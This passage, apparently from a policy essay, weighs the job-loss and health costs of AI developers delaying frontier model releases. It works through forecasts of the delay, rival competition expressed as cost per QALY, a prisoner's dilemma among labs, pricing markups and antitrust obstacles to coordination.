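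The delay will hardly affect workers or patients. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of only two to three days for the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works, and he thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so most of the progress does too. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about three and a half to five months.

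Even five months is short compared with the ten years that separate Levy Yeyati's two transitions. Delaying everything equally also postpones the peak in job losses without lowering it, so workers benefit only if somebody uses the time to expand retraining or save money. Slowing the development of models as a whole also delays the medical progress that depends on them. Slower adoption by employers would spread out the job losses without delaying biologists' work, but a company that trains models has less control over adoption than over its own training runs.

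Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a broader case for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels." He was speaking after a security breach, but the reasoning also applies to jobs.

### If a rival would release anyway

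A developer that holds back may only hand the business to a competitor. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

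Competition changes the sum a great deal, for jobs as well as cures. If a rival is three months behind in the concentrated version, withholding spares each worker only $3,000, and all of them together $300 million. If the 2,000 deaths fall evenly over a year, a three-month delay in the cure costs 500 lives, or 7,500 QALYs. The cost of releasing depends on which products the rival would copy:

| What the rival would supply three months later | QALYs that release adds | Pay that release costs | Cost per QALY |
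|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,000 | $12 billion | $400,000 |
| The automation only | 30,000 | $300 million | $10,000 |
| The cure only | 7,500 | $12 billion | $1.6 million |
| Both | 7,500 | $300 million | $40,000 |

At $120,000 per QALY, release fails the test if no rival exists and passes easily if a rival would supply both. The second row, where a rival would supply the office software but not the health gains, may be the most realistic for a drug, since competitors can match the software quickly but a patent may keep them from selling the same molecule. But a developer can't assume this if its contribution to medicine is a general model, because its rivals will have one too.

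The objection holds for one company at a time. If four developers are each three months apart, withholding by any one of them would save workers only $300 million. If all four withheld, workers would keep the whole $12 billion for as long as the agreement lasted, but patients would lose all 30,000 QALYs. The cost per QALY would again be $400,000. If a QALY is valued at $120,000, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each alone should release but all four together should hold back.

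A company's choice may also change what its rivals do, and Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends on this. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his own account, and it concerns safety practices. Rivals would give up much more revenue by declining to sell software that replaces staff than by adopting those practices, so they have less reason to copy a company that declines.

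Competition also weakens a single company's power over prices. In Lehr and Restrepo's extension to several sellers, the profit and efficiency part of M is divided by the number of sellers. Using their other numbers, four identical sellers that care only about profit would charge a markup of about 8% instead of 32%, and pay in a $60,000 job would fall to about $32,300. With prices already near cost, a socially minded company would charge more mainly for the sake of stability, but its customers could then easily switch to another seller. Their advice to lower prices therefore suits a monopoly better than the market Amodei describes. Paying for retraining or wage insurance avoids this problem because it can help workers whichever company sold the software.

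A joint slowdown would avoid the problem if the companies could trust one another. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism loosely modeled on nuclear arms treaties. It said a pause would last only if the leading developers took part and could show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company wanted to slow down.

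The law is another obstacle to an agreement between companies to protect jobs. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. An agreement to protect jobs would be harder to defend than one to prevent accidents, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting sales, and customers would pay higher prices.
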